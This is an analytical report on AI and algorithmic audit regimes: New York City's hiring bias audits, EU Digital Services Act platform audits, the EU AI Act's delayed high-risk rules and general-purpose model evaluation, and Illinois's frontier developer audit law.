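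*Applied and Filtered* (2026) found something similar at Barcelona's public employment agency. Women were 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those who got jobs, so a New York-style audit would have found nothing wrong. But when the researchers followed applicants through each stage, they found that women reached the shortlist for full-time jobs at about 76% of the men's rate.

### One problem or seventeen

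The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly in response to complaints, and it received few. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the city council that her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

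The department had also checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data, and publication. DLA Piper reports that the city's staff hadn't followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Even a perfect check of those 32 companies would have missed the employers that published no audits, where the worst violations probably are. The department had taken the names from work by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, who had listed the companies because those companies had published audits.

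The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints or to investigate all 17 of the potential ones. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned companies in November that the department had more money, more staff and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. Connecticut based part of its new AI law on New York's but left out the audits. From October 2027, its employers will instead have to tell applicants about the software (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

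### Europe's largest platforms

Under the DSA, the European Commission, not the company, decides which services must be audited. It names each platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It named the first 19 in April 2023, and all 19 had published an audit by the end of 2024.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gave existing audit firms a new service to sell but brought few new firms into the market. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, one of the busiest auditors in New York, audited Wikipedia. The big firms already had staff, clients and procedures, and many already had relationships with the platforms, as Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* points out.

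The auditor has to give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that every audit in 2024 except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 19 of the 23 services that published audits in 2025 received a negative opinion overall. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one.

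A few failures are enough to make an auditor's overall opinion negative, and platforms have many obligations. Google (2024) listed about 65 for YouTube. Across all the services, auditors gave negative opinions on 11% of obligations in 2024 and 6% in 2025. At the 6% rate, a service with 65 obligations would fail about four.

When someone reports illegal content, a platform must promptly tell them its decision and how to appeal. In 2025 auditors gave 43% of the services a negative opinion on this duty, up from 15% the year before. An auditor can check compliance by sampling reports and looking at when and how the platform responded.

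KPMG, one of the auditors, describes the overall trend as steady improvement. For example, negative opinions on compliance with the rules about explaining recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see, disappeared in 2025. Platforms may well have fixed their explanations, but more lenient auditing could also explain the change.

### The duties auditors wouldn't judge

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. In 2024 auditors declined to give an opinion on these duties for four of the 19 services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok). In 2025 they reached no conclusion on the main risk-assessment duties for 18% of services, and none on the duty to reduce risks for 17%.

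When auditors skipped an obligation, the usual reason was that the Commission was already investigating. An auditor could argue that the Commission might hold evidence the auditor hadn't seen. EY skipped 14 of Facebook's obligations for this reason. An industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong had recommended this approach, and Albert suspects the firms were worried about liability if the Commission later disagreed with them.

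Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for skipping anything. An auditor who stays silent wherever the regulator has suspicions is also silent where a second opinion would be most useful. (The Commission could at least use its own findings, but the public would have to wait for them, perhaps for years.)

FTI, by contrast, gave X negative opinions on systemic risk even though the Commission was investigating X for the same thing. Among other failures, X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but never produced it. X declined to act on FTI's recommendations about systemic risk and hired a different auditor, BDO, for the following year. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

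X may have had other reasons for switching auditors, which is legal. But other auditors can see that X replaced the only firm that gave a negative opinion on systemic risk in the first year. This is the weakness of having companies pay their own auditors, and it matters more in a market with only 25 clients.

Where auditors did give opinions, they often let the platform set the standards it was audited against. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY wouldn't interpret the law, so EY checked Facebook against Meta's own definitions. For example, Meta had decided that "timely" handling of a complaint meant within 72 hours. That may be reasonable, but Holznagel found no case in which EY told Meta that one of its definitions was wrong.

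Some auditors would rather not have this discretion. Forvis Mazars, an audit firm, asked the Commission or an independent body to set common criteria, and proposed using each platform's own criteria until then. Without common criteria, auditors interpret the same rule differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight platforms on the duty to let influencers label paid posts. All eight platforms passed, although their auditors understood the duty differently and some checked it much more thoroughly than others.

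The auditors also did little testing. Platforms must offer users a feed that isn't based on profiling, but campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't keep this setting when users chose it. Anyone with a phone could have checked this, yet EY's audits didn't raise it as a problem. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied all 19 of the first reports and also found significant problems with how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

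The audits are weakest on the algorithms themselves. EY's report on YouTube expressly gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of its algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. The DSA entitles auditors to all relevant data, including data about algorithms, so lack of access is a poor excuse. Most evaluators of frontier models lack such a right.

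### Why the two laws had different results

| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | The employer | The European Commission |
| Published audits | 18 among 391 employers sampled in 2023 | All 19 services in 2024; 23 of 25 in 2025 |
| Who does most of the audits | Small specialist firms | EY, Deloitte and KPMG |
| What the auditor checks | One set of ratios | Dozens of legal duties |
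| Who sets the pass mark | Nobody | Often the platform |
| Enforcement | A city agency that relies on complaints | 15 investigations and one fine by January 2026 |

Scope probably accounts for most of the difference in the number of audits. The Commission has a list of 25 services and can check within an afternoon which ones haven't published an audit. As of December 2025, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX.com hadn't. New York has no list, so its enforcers would have to investigate each employer's hiring process to find out whether it needed an audit. More enforcement would help, but a narrower definition of who may opt out would make each hour of enforcement more productive.

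Company size seems less important. Large platforms can easily afford an audit, but so can most of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. Gerchick and colleagues found New York audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, while Wikipedia, which is run by a non-profit, had its audit on time. Size may matter more during the audit itself, because an auditor that already sells other services to a platform has more to lose by offending it.

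The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules. Platforms therefore take the duty to buy an audit seriously. But the Commission's investigations also gave cautious auditors a reason to withhold their conclusions.

Neither law gave auditors a good standard. New York prescribed a calculation so narrow that an auditor can do it correctly and learn little about bias. The EU set broad duties with no agreed measure of success, so auditors mostly checked whether platforms had the right documents.

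Immature science explains some of this. Nobody knows how to measure reliably whether a recommender system is harming an election, and EY couldn't have done so even for a bigger fee. But auditors in New York could have avoided random numbers, and EY could have tried Facebook's feed setting, without any scientific advance. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) proposes that DSA auditors sample platforms' content and analyse its legality, which is laborious but straightforward. FTI did more than its competitors under the same law and with the same science, although Albert notes that even its criticisms were mainly about procedure.

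The two laws support part of the circular explanation for the shortage of AI auditors. Once companies had to buy audits, firms offered them in time for the first deadlines. But these firms could mostly use skills they already had, in employment statistics or in checking corporate records. A mandate for frontier models would cover so few developers that none could quietly opt out the way New York's employers did. But an auditor asked whether a model could help someone build a weapon would be in much the same position as EY was with YouTube's systemic risks, and could answer by checking that the developer had written a risk assessment.

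## Why did the European Union postpone its high-risk AI rules?

The European Union postponed its high-risk AI rules because the necessary standards and assessors were not ready. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, was due to require assessments of high-risk AI systems from August 2026, and lawmakers had expected both to be in place by then. Six days before the deadline, an amending law came into force that moved it to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and set a deadline of August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Governments and standards committees were responsible for most of what arrived late, and the Act guarantees assessors far fewer clients than people often assume. The delay is therefore weak evidence against the idea that assessors will appear once the law guarantees them clients.

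### Who needs an outside assessor?

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, a company must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements in areas such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The Act states these requirements broadly. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure.

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them, and the European Commission then checks that they match the law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that follow standards that pass this check get a presumption of conformity. A company can ignore the standards, but it then has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means and persuade a regulator that its reading is right.

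The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including education, employment, law enforcement and identifying people from their faces or voices. Annex I lists EU product laws. If a product covered by one of those laws already needs outside assessment, AI is high-risk when it is that product or a safety component of it.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's national accreditation body, found in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that providers (the Act's term for companies that develop AI systems) assess most of the uses in Annex III themselves. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, a public regulator takes the place of the notified body for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use.

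| AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions | A notified body, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission |
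| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |
| AI in vehicles, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery | Whoever the product's own law requires, outside the AI Act's procedures |

Under the AI Act, a company that makes software for ranking job applicants can declare its own compliance and sell the software in all 27 member states. It must first check its quality management system and technical documentation, which a regulator can inspect later. This process creates no paid work for outside assessors, whereas New York requires employers that rely on such software to buy an independent bias audit.

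A provider can also decide that its system isn't high-risk, even for a use listed in Annex III, because the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. New York's employers used a similar loophole, although the Act requires the provider to write down its reasons.

The AI Act's rules for products can leave dangerous software out of the high-risk category. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical software that helps doctors make decisions that could cause a patient's death. Medical-device law puts such software in its highest risk class but exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment. The AI Act doesn't treat the software as high-risk because, for products, that classification depends on whether product law requires outside assessment. More generally, adding AI to a product can make it more dangerous without changing who has to check it.

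When a notified body is involved under the Act's own procedure, it audits the provider's quality management system, reads the technical documentation, examines the training and testing data, and can run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. This is closer to an examination of the product than ISO/IEC 42001 certification is. The notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

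Demand for assessments by notified bodies will fall once the standards are finished. A biometrics company must use a notified body until there are standards for it to apply, and can then assess itself. Some product manufacturers have a similar choice. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a compilation of the official reasons for the amending law, confirms that manufacturers who add high-risk AI to a product don't automatically have to use a notified body if the product's own law lets them rely on standards instead. The delay to standards therefore increased the need for assessors when there weren't any. An assessment firm that hires biometrics specialists now may also lose some of their customers when the standards are finished.

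### What wasn't ready

The standards were delayed before the rules were. In May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, but none were delivered by then. In October 2025 the two organisations adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final vote if national members respond favourably during the consultation stage, called the enquiry. The committee then deals with members' comments in the next version.

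The organisations also let a smaller group finish the most delayed drafts. According to CMS, a law firm, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their concern is reasonable, because companies may build their compliance around a standard with known faults that the committee has put off correcting. But if the drafts had continued at their old pace, the deadline would have been meaningless.

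The fast track has produced at least one standard, EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. EVS, the Estonian standards body, describes it as one of the first building blocks of a larger set. It covers Article 17 of the Act, on how a provider manages quality, so it concerns the company more than the AI. A biometrics company can't assess itself using this standard alone, because self-assessment also requires standards for the system's own properties.

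Those standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft at the enquiry stage in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard reached the same stage that month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its publication for January 2027. The management standard was finished first, as it was at ISO, perhaps because it is easier to agree on how a company should keep records than on how to measure whether a system is robust. This gives some support to the view that immature science is the obstacle, though slow committees can delay an easy standard too.

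National governments were late as well. By 2 August 2025, each member state was supposed to have a market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules, and a notifying authority, which designates notified bodies. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had designated both, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Another twelve had appointed one authority, had announced plans or had legislation pending, and six had taken no visible steps.

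A testing firm can't become a notified body in a country where nobody has the power to designate it. Some firms went as far as they could by obtaining accreditation, but only designation by a member state allows a firm to issue the certificates that the Act requires. DEKRA, a German testing company, obtained accreditation for biometric AI from the Dutch accreditation council and describes itself as the first to do so. On 24 March, BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council. BSI's sales page for the service, *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*, advertises the accreditation but doesn't mention designation.

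Few bodies, if any, appear to have been designated under the AI Act. After the EU settled on the new dates, Team-NB wrote that designation couldn't begin until the EU and member states had adopted further implementing rules, which might happen in early 2027 if legislators acted quickly. If that is right, no medical-device body will be designated by the end of 2026. A body that assesses only biometrics might be designated sooner.

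The order of events matters for the circular explanation of the shortage. At least two firms invested in accreditation before they had guaranteed clients because they believed the law was coming, which is roughly what supporters of mandates predict. They then had to wait for governments and standards committees, much as the Pentagon's assessors had to wait for background checks.

### From a conditional delay to fixed dates

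On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites consultations that revealed delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies, and a lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools. Under the proposal, once the Commission had confirmed that standards or other adequate support existed, the high-risk rules would apply six months later for Annex III systems and twelve months later for products. Without that confirmation, they would still apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

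The Commission carried out no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Niestadt (2026) notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that not everyone agreed. The Commission did estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs. That estimate doesn't include any harm that earlier rules might have prevented, so it can't show whether the delay was worthwhile.

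Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the condition and kept the final dates. *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026) records the June vote on their agreement, which became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation came into force on 27 July, three days after publication instead of the usual twenty, so that it would take effect before the old deadline of 2 August.

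The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

| High-risk AI systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The recitals give much the same reasons as the Commission did. Standards were late, and so were the common specifications, which are rules the Commission itself can adopt if standards don't arrive. Other guidance and national authorities were also late. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would raise compliance costs by more than they could justify.

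Companies probably lost little time when the final law set fixed dates instead of conditional ones. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the cybersecurity standard is published in January 2027 and takes as long, it will have legal effect around April. Under the Commission's proposal, the Annex III rules could then have applied from about October 2027, two months before the date in the final law. Further delays to the standard could not have pushed the rules past that date, because the proposal had the same final deadline. The fixed date also gave companies and assessors a date they could budget for.

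The amending law is also meant to get assessors designated faster. A firm that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can make a single application if the product law allows it. Bodies that already assess products can check high-risk AI in them without an AI Act designation if an authority has examined their independence, impartiality, integrity and staff, but they must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028.

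The recitals describe this temporary permission as lasting 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the product rules apply. A body that applied on the last possible day would have those six months to obtain its designation and certify its clients' products. Requalifying medical-device bodies under the 2017 law took years, so a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on a body finishing in that time.

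Assessors' designations will be fairly specific. The new Annex XIV has codes for each kind of biometric system and each product law, and for the type of technology, such as systems that process images or generative AI. Agentic AI comes under a separate code for emerging technologies. These codes should prevent a firm whose expertise is in lifts from certifying a language model, but they also divide a small supply of assessors into smaller groups.

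### Who wanted more time, and who didn't

Industry groups mostly argued that companies couldn't comply with rules that hadn't been fully explained. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates tied to standards and official guidance. Connect Europe and GSMA, two telecommunications associations, wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, also supported a delay but preferred fixed dates. Niestadt's summary of these positions shows that even companies that wanted more time disagreed about whether to accept uncertain dates in exchange.

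Notified bodies also doubted that the timetable was possible, though they might seem to gain most from early enforcement. Team-NB warned in October 2025 that a shortage of notified bodies would hinder the Act and keep new products off the market. It blamed governments for much of the problem and later complained that almost two years had gone largely unused.

Even before the proposal came out, civil society groups and trade unions had called on the Commission to stop any attempt to reopen the AI Act. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay itself and to several changes that the Commission had described as targeted. During the postponement, people can lose a job or a loan because of a system that no one, including its maker, had to assess.

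The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the aim of solving the Act's practical problems, but opposed a plan to stop registering systems that providers had decided weren't high-risk. They also wanted companies to still be required to train staff in AI.

The objectors succeeded in keeping the registration requirement. Providers must still enter those systems in an EU database, though with fewer details, and national authorities can request the assessment behind the decision to exempt them. Unlike New York's enforcers, EU inspectors will be able to see which companies have exempted themselves and pick some to check.

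The shortage of outside assessors justified only part of the postponement. A company with a new biometric system could hardly have complied in August 2026 if no designated body existed to assess it. But makers of hiring or credit software didn't need an outside assessor. They could have assessed their own systems without harmonised standards, though at greater expense and with more risk of error. The case for delaying the rules for these systems was that standards and regulators were missing. Lawmakers could have set a later date for biometrics than for everything else.

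### Time to prepare or a reason to wait?

BSI (2026), a notified body, warned in its position paper on the Commission's proposal that delay slows the build-up of assessors and that prolonged uncertainty "risks discouraging investment". BSI was already spending on AI specialists and procedures. It asked for any postponement to be short and for fixed dates, which it called "hard backstops".

Suppose a firm in this position spends €100,000 a month on a team of AI assessors. BSI obtained its accreditation about four months before the original deadline for biometrics and 20 months before the new one. The team would cost €400,000 over the shorter period and €2 million over the longer one. If the firm eventually has ten clients, it would need to recover €200,000 from each to cover the wait, instead of €40,000.

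BSI can probably afford to wait for the high-risk rules because it also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 and tests algorithms and datasets. A new firm that planned to rely on income from AI Act assessments doesn't have that other work. The delay therefore favours large existing bodies over newcomers, who might have added more to the total assessment capacity.

Postponement also permanently removes some potential clients for certifiers. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 in any case. The recitals extend this exemption to every later unit of the same type and model. A company with a finished product now has 16 more months to launch it and avoid the assessment. AI systems change so often that many will lose the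 exemption, but someone has to notice the change and decide it is significant.

Team-NB complained about cost as much as timing. It reported in its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* that keeping specialists qualified was becoming considerably more expensive. It also blamed high assessment costs on manufacturers' uneven preparation, which it attributed to frequent changes and extensions to the rules. A manufacturer that expects another extension prepares late and sends incomplete documents, and the notified body's scarce specialists spend time asking for the rest. Team-NB asked the Commission to consider ways of reimbursing notified bodies so that none had to close for financial reasons.

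Notified bodies have an interest in being paid for extra work, and Team-NB gives no figures for these costs. Its account of manufacturers is still believable because the same thing happened when the EU extended its medical device deadlines.

BSI's requests also weren't entirely consistent. It wanted firm dates for its future clients but flexibility about when notified bodies had to seek designation, so that they could plan around demand and avoid rushed applications. AI providers could make the same argument about their own deadlines. BSI had better grounds for its doubts about competence. When authorities approved bodies to assess medical devices, they checked whether the staff understood medical devices, but they couldn't test them on the AI Act because it didn't exist yet.

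Lawmakers accepted some of BSI's advice. They fixed the dates, kept medical devices under the AI Act's direct requirements, and restored notified bodies' power to examine the data used to train and test AI in products, which the Commission's proposal would have removed. That power probably matters more to assessors than moving the dates by a few months, since it affects what a certificate is worth. But lawmakers moved machinery out of the direct requirements and kept the deadline for designation.

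The extra time will help only if governments use it to ensure that authorities can designate notified bodies. Team-NB expects less than two years between the start of designation and the deadline for products, and in that time authorities must approve the bodies and the bodies must assess the products. The EU could easily justify another postponement in 2028 on the same grounds as the one in 2026, and assessors who suspect it will do so have good reason to hire slowly.

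### General-purpose models

The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These rules have applied since August 2025, and they don't involve notified bodies or certificates. A company that offers a chatbot as a hiring tool may have to carry out a conformity assessment of the tool, but the general-purpose rules cover the underlying model.

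The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" such as help with biological weapons, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it doesn't require outsiders to do the evaluating. It presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Independent experts drafted it with the Commission's support. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it that year, but Meta declined.

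Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk before its release, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. After release, signatories also agree to give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Most evaluators have lacked these kinds of access.

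Outside testing before release has two exceptions. A developer doesn't need it for a model that it can show is at least as safe as an accepted earlier one. This exception should rarely cover a company's most capable new model, because greater abilities usually bring greater risks. It makes sense for smaller or cheaper versions, which would otherwise take up evaluators' time.

The other exception applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. If no suitable evaluator responds, the developer can proceed but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

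This is a practical answer to the problem lawmakers faced with high-risk systems. The Code creates demand for outside evaluators but doesn't halt a release if there are too few of them, so a shortage is no reason to postpone the Code. But a company that would rather not be tested has little reason to make the job attractive. It could offer short notice, limited access or a low fee, and then report that its search had failed. A public call for evaluators would at least leave evidence, because those who applied could say so.

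Signing a code has limited legal effect. Under the recitals, codes give no presumption of conformity, unlike harmonised standards, although developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate to show how they comply. Meta and other companies that didn't sign must comply with the same law in some other way, without a specific promise to use outsiders.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The legal power to evaluate models does not ensure that the Commission's AI Office can do so well.

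Little is publicly known about whether signatories have kept their promise on external evaluation. A developer may name its outside testers without showing whether the testers met the Code's conditions or had enough access. A signature is also not a reliable guide to a company's behaviour, since Meta, which had not signed, joined METR's pilot alongside three companies that had.

The AI Office is better placed to judge because signatories send it a report on each model. The report must include any reports from external evaluators or explain why there weren't any, but signatories don't have to publish all of it. So far, the visible enforcement has concerned other matters. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A month earlier, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) had described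 criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement.

The AI Office could publish how often developers failed to find a qualified evaluator and what terms they had offered, without revealing anything about their models. That would help show whether Europe has too few evaluators or too few clients for them.

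## Which are US lawmakers creating first, the auditors or the duty to be audited?

Illinois created the duty first, while California started with the auditors. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to pay for an independent audit every year, although the state has no system for approving auditors. California must publish criteria for approving auditors by the same date, but its law doesn't require anyone to hire them. Connecticut is offering companies an advantage in court if they get certified. Two members of Congress have drafted a bill that would create the auditors and the duty together, but Congress hasn't passed it.

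### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The state's House had passed it 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it. Like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, it requires the largest developers to report serious incidents and publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Only Illinois also requires an audit, according to a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

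The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and whose corporate group had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the one the EU uses for the most capable models. The revenue test exempts small companies, but it also means that a company such as Safe Superintelligence Inc. could train an extremely capable model without earning enough to need an audit.

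The Act treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision.

The Illinois Act limits the audit to Section 10, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. Section 10 requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

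The developer that claims its model refuses dangerous biology requests might promise in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to add stronger safeguards if the results pass a certain threshold. An Illinois auditor would check that the company ran the tests, compared the results with the threshold and added the safeguards when it should have. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model or to judge whether the threshold was sensible.

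The framework must cover ten topics, including cybersecurity and incident response, but the Act mostly requires the developer to describe its approach and sets no minimum level of safety. A developer that promises little can therefore pass an audit more easily than one that promises a lot.

Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer says its model can't help anyone build a weapon, an auditor who takes this clause seriously may want more evidence than the developer's own tests. But the clause exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a less demanding auditor could just check that the developer had some grounds for its claim.

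The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from Section 10, assess the company's internal controls and explain how the auditor reached its conclusions. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, as long as it explains what kind of material it removed and why. The state also gets a redacted copy. The developer can make redactions even when officials ask for access, so officials may never see the full report.

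If a developer skips its audit or breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The $1 million maximum is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company the duty covers, and is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to cost. The embarrassment of being the only large developer without an audit would probably deter a company more than the fine.

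### Who could do these audits?

An Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". It must also show competence and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly didn't require auditors to hold a licence, pass an exam or register.

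James and Chase Malackowski, co-founders of an AI assurance company, wrote in July that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Their Chicago Tribune column, which also appeared in The Korea Times as *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), considers the likely auditors. Large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against a set of controls, but they have yet to combine that method with expertise in frontier models. Specialist evaluators have the expertise, but they test models and don't certify that companies have followed rules. Many also have research relationships with developers, which the Malackowskis think the law forbids.

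That last point goes too far, because the law forbids financial interests, not research relationships. But it doesn't define a financial interest, so lawyers could argue about whether METR's free credits from developers count. The law also lets an auditor contract with experts instead of employing them. An accounting firm could sign the report and hire an evaluator to help, much as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

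The Malackowskis support the Illinois law. They think new technologies go through a regular sequence in which someone finds a way to measure the danger, a profession forms around the measurement, and people in the market then take it seriously. They cite the Securities Acts as an example of lawmakers building a profession, but accountants were already auditing most companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, before the Acts passed. Illinois is therefore asking more of AI auditors than Congress asked of accountants.

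NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet businesses, drew the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. It told the Illinois House in May that developers would risk heavy penalties unless they hired auditors who don't exist to apply standards that don't exist. It also objected that the law's terms were too vague to audit, asking, for example, whether "meaningful" human oversight means that a person reviews every decision an AI makes, or every tenth one. It argued that an audit becomes "theater" if auditors have to guess. NetChoice added that developers can't spend the money they use for compliance on research, including safety research, and that investors would prefer states with clearer rules.

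Parts of this case don't apply to the law Illinois enacted. NetChoice objected to a ban on deploying models with an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a definition of child safety risk, but neither is in the final text. It also worried about start-ups, but those with less than $500 million in revenue don't need an audit. Developers would also gain little by moving their offices out of Illinois, since the large ones offer their models nationwide.

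The objection about standards is stronger. "Generally accepted auditing standards" is an accounting term that covers matters such as planning an audit and gathering enough evidence. Accountants already use similar standards for SOC 2 reports on companies' security controls. These standards can help an auditor establish whether a developer followed its own procedure for testing a model, but not whether the test was any good. NetChoice is wrong to call compliance impossible, because the Illinois law mainly requires auditors to check that developers followed their procedures. The claim would be nearly right if the law mainly required auditors to judge the quality of the tests.

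NetChoice wanted legislators to remove the audit clause. Failing that, it suggested an independent study of whether the necessary auditors and standards exist or could exist, with any duty taking effect only once they are in place. A study would be useful, and Illinois could still commission one. But delaying the duty until auditors exist would bring back the deadlock that a mandate is meant to break.

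### Is the delay long enough?

Illinois left just under 18 months between the signing of its law and the start of the duty to be audited. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes this period as time for the AI safety community to build the necessary expertise.

There are probably already enough people to do the audits. If the law covers six developers and each audit takes eight people six months, the audits need 24 person-years of work, which is 8% of what a field of 300 specialists can do in a year. Some specialists will have conflicts of interest and most have other work, but accounting firms can supply many of the remaining staff. Auditors also don't have to wait for the state to approve them.

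The law makes preparation easier in two ways. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of filers. Auditors will therefore know their likely clients a year before the duty begins, unlike in New York City. California has also required safety frameworks since January 2026, so auditors can practise on real ones. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers commission a trial audit before audits become mandatory.

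The Act also sets no date by which an auditor must finish. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor from January 2028, but it could apparently hire its first one late that year and publish the report in 2029.

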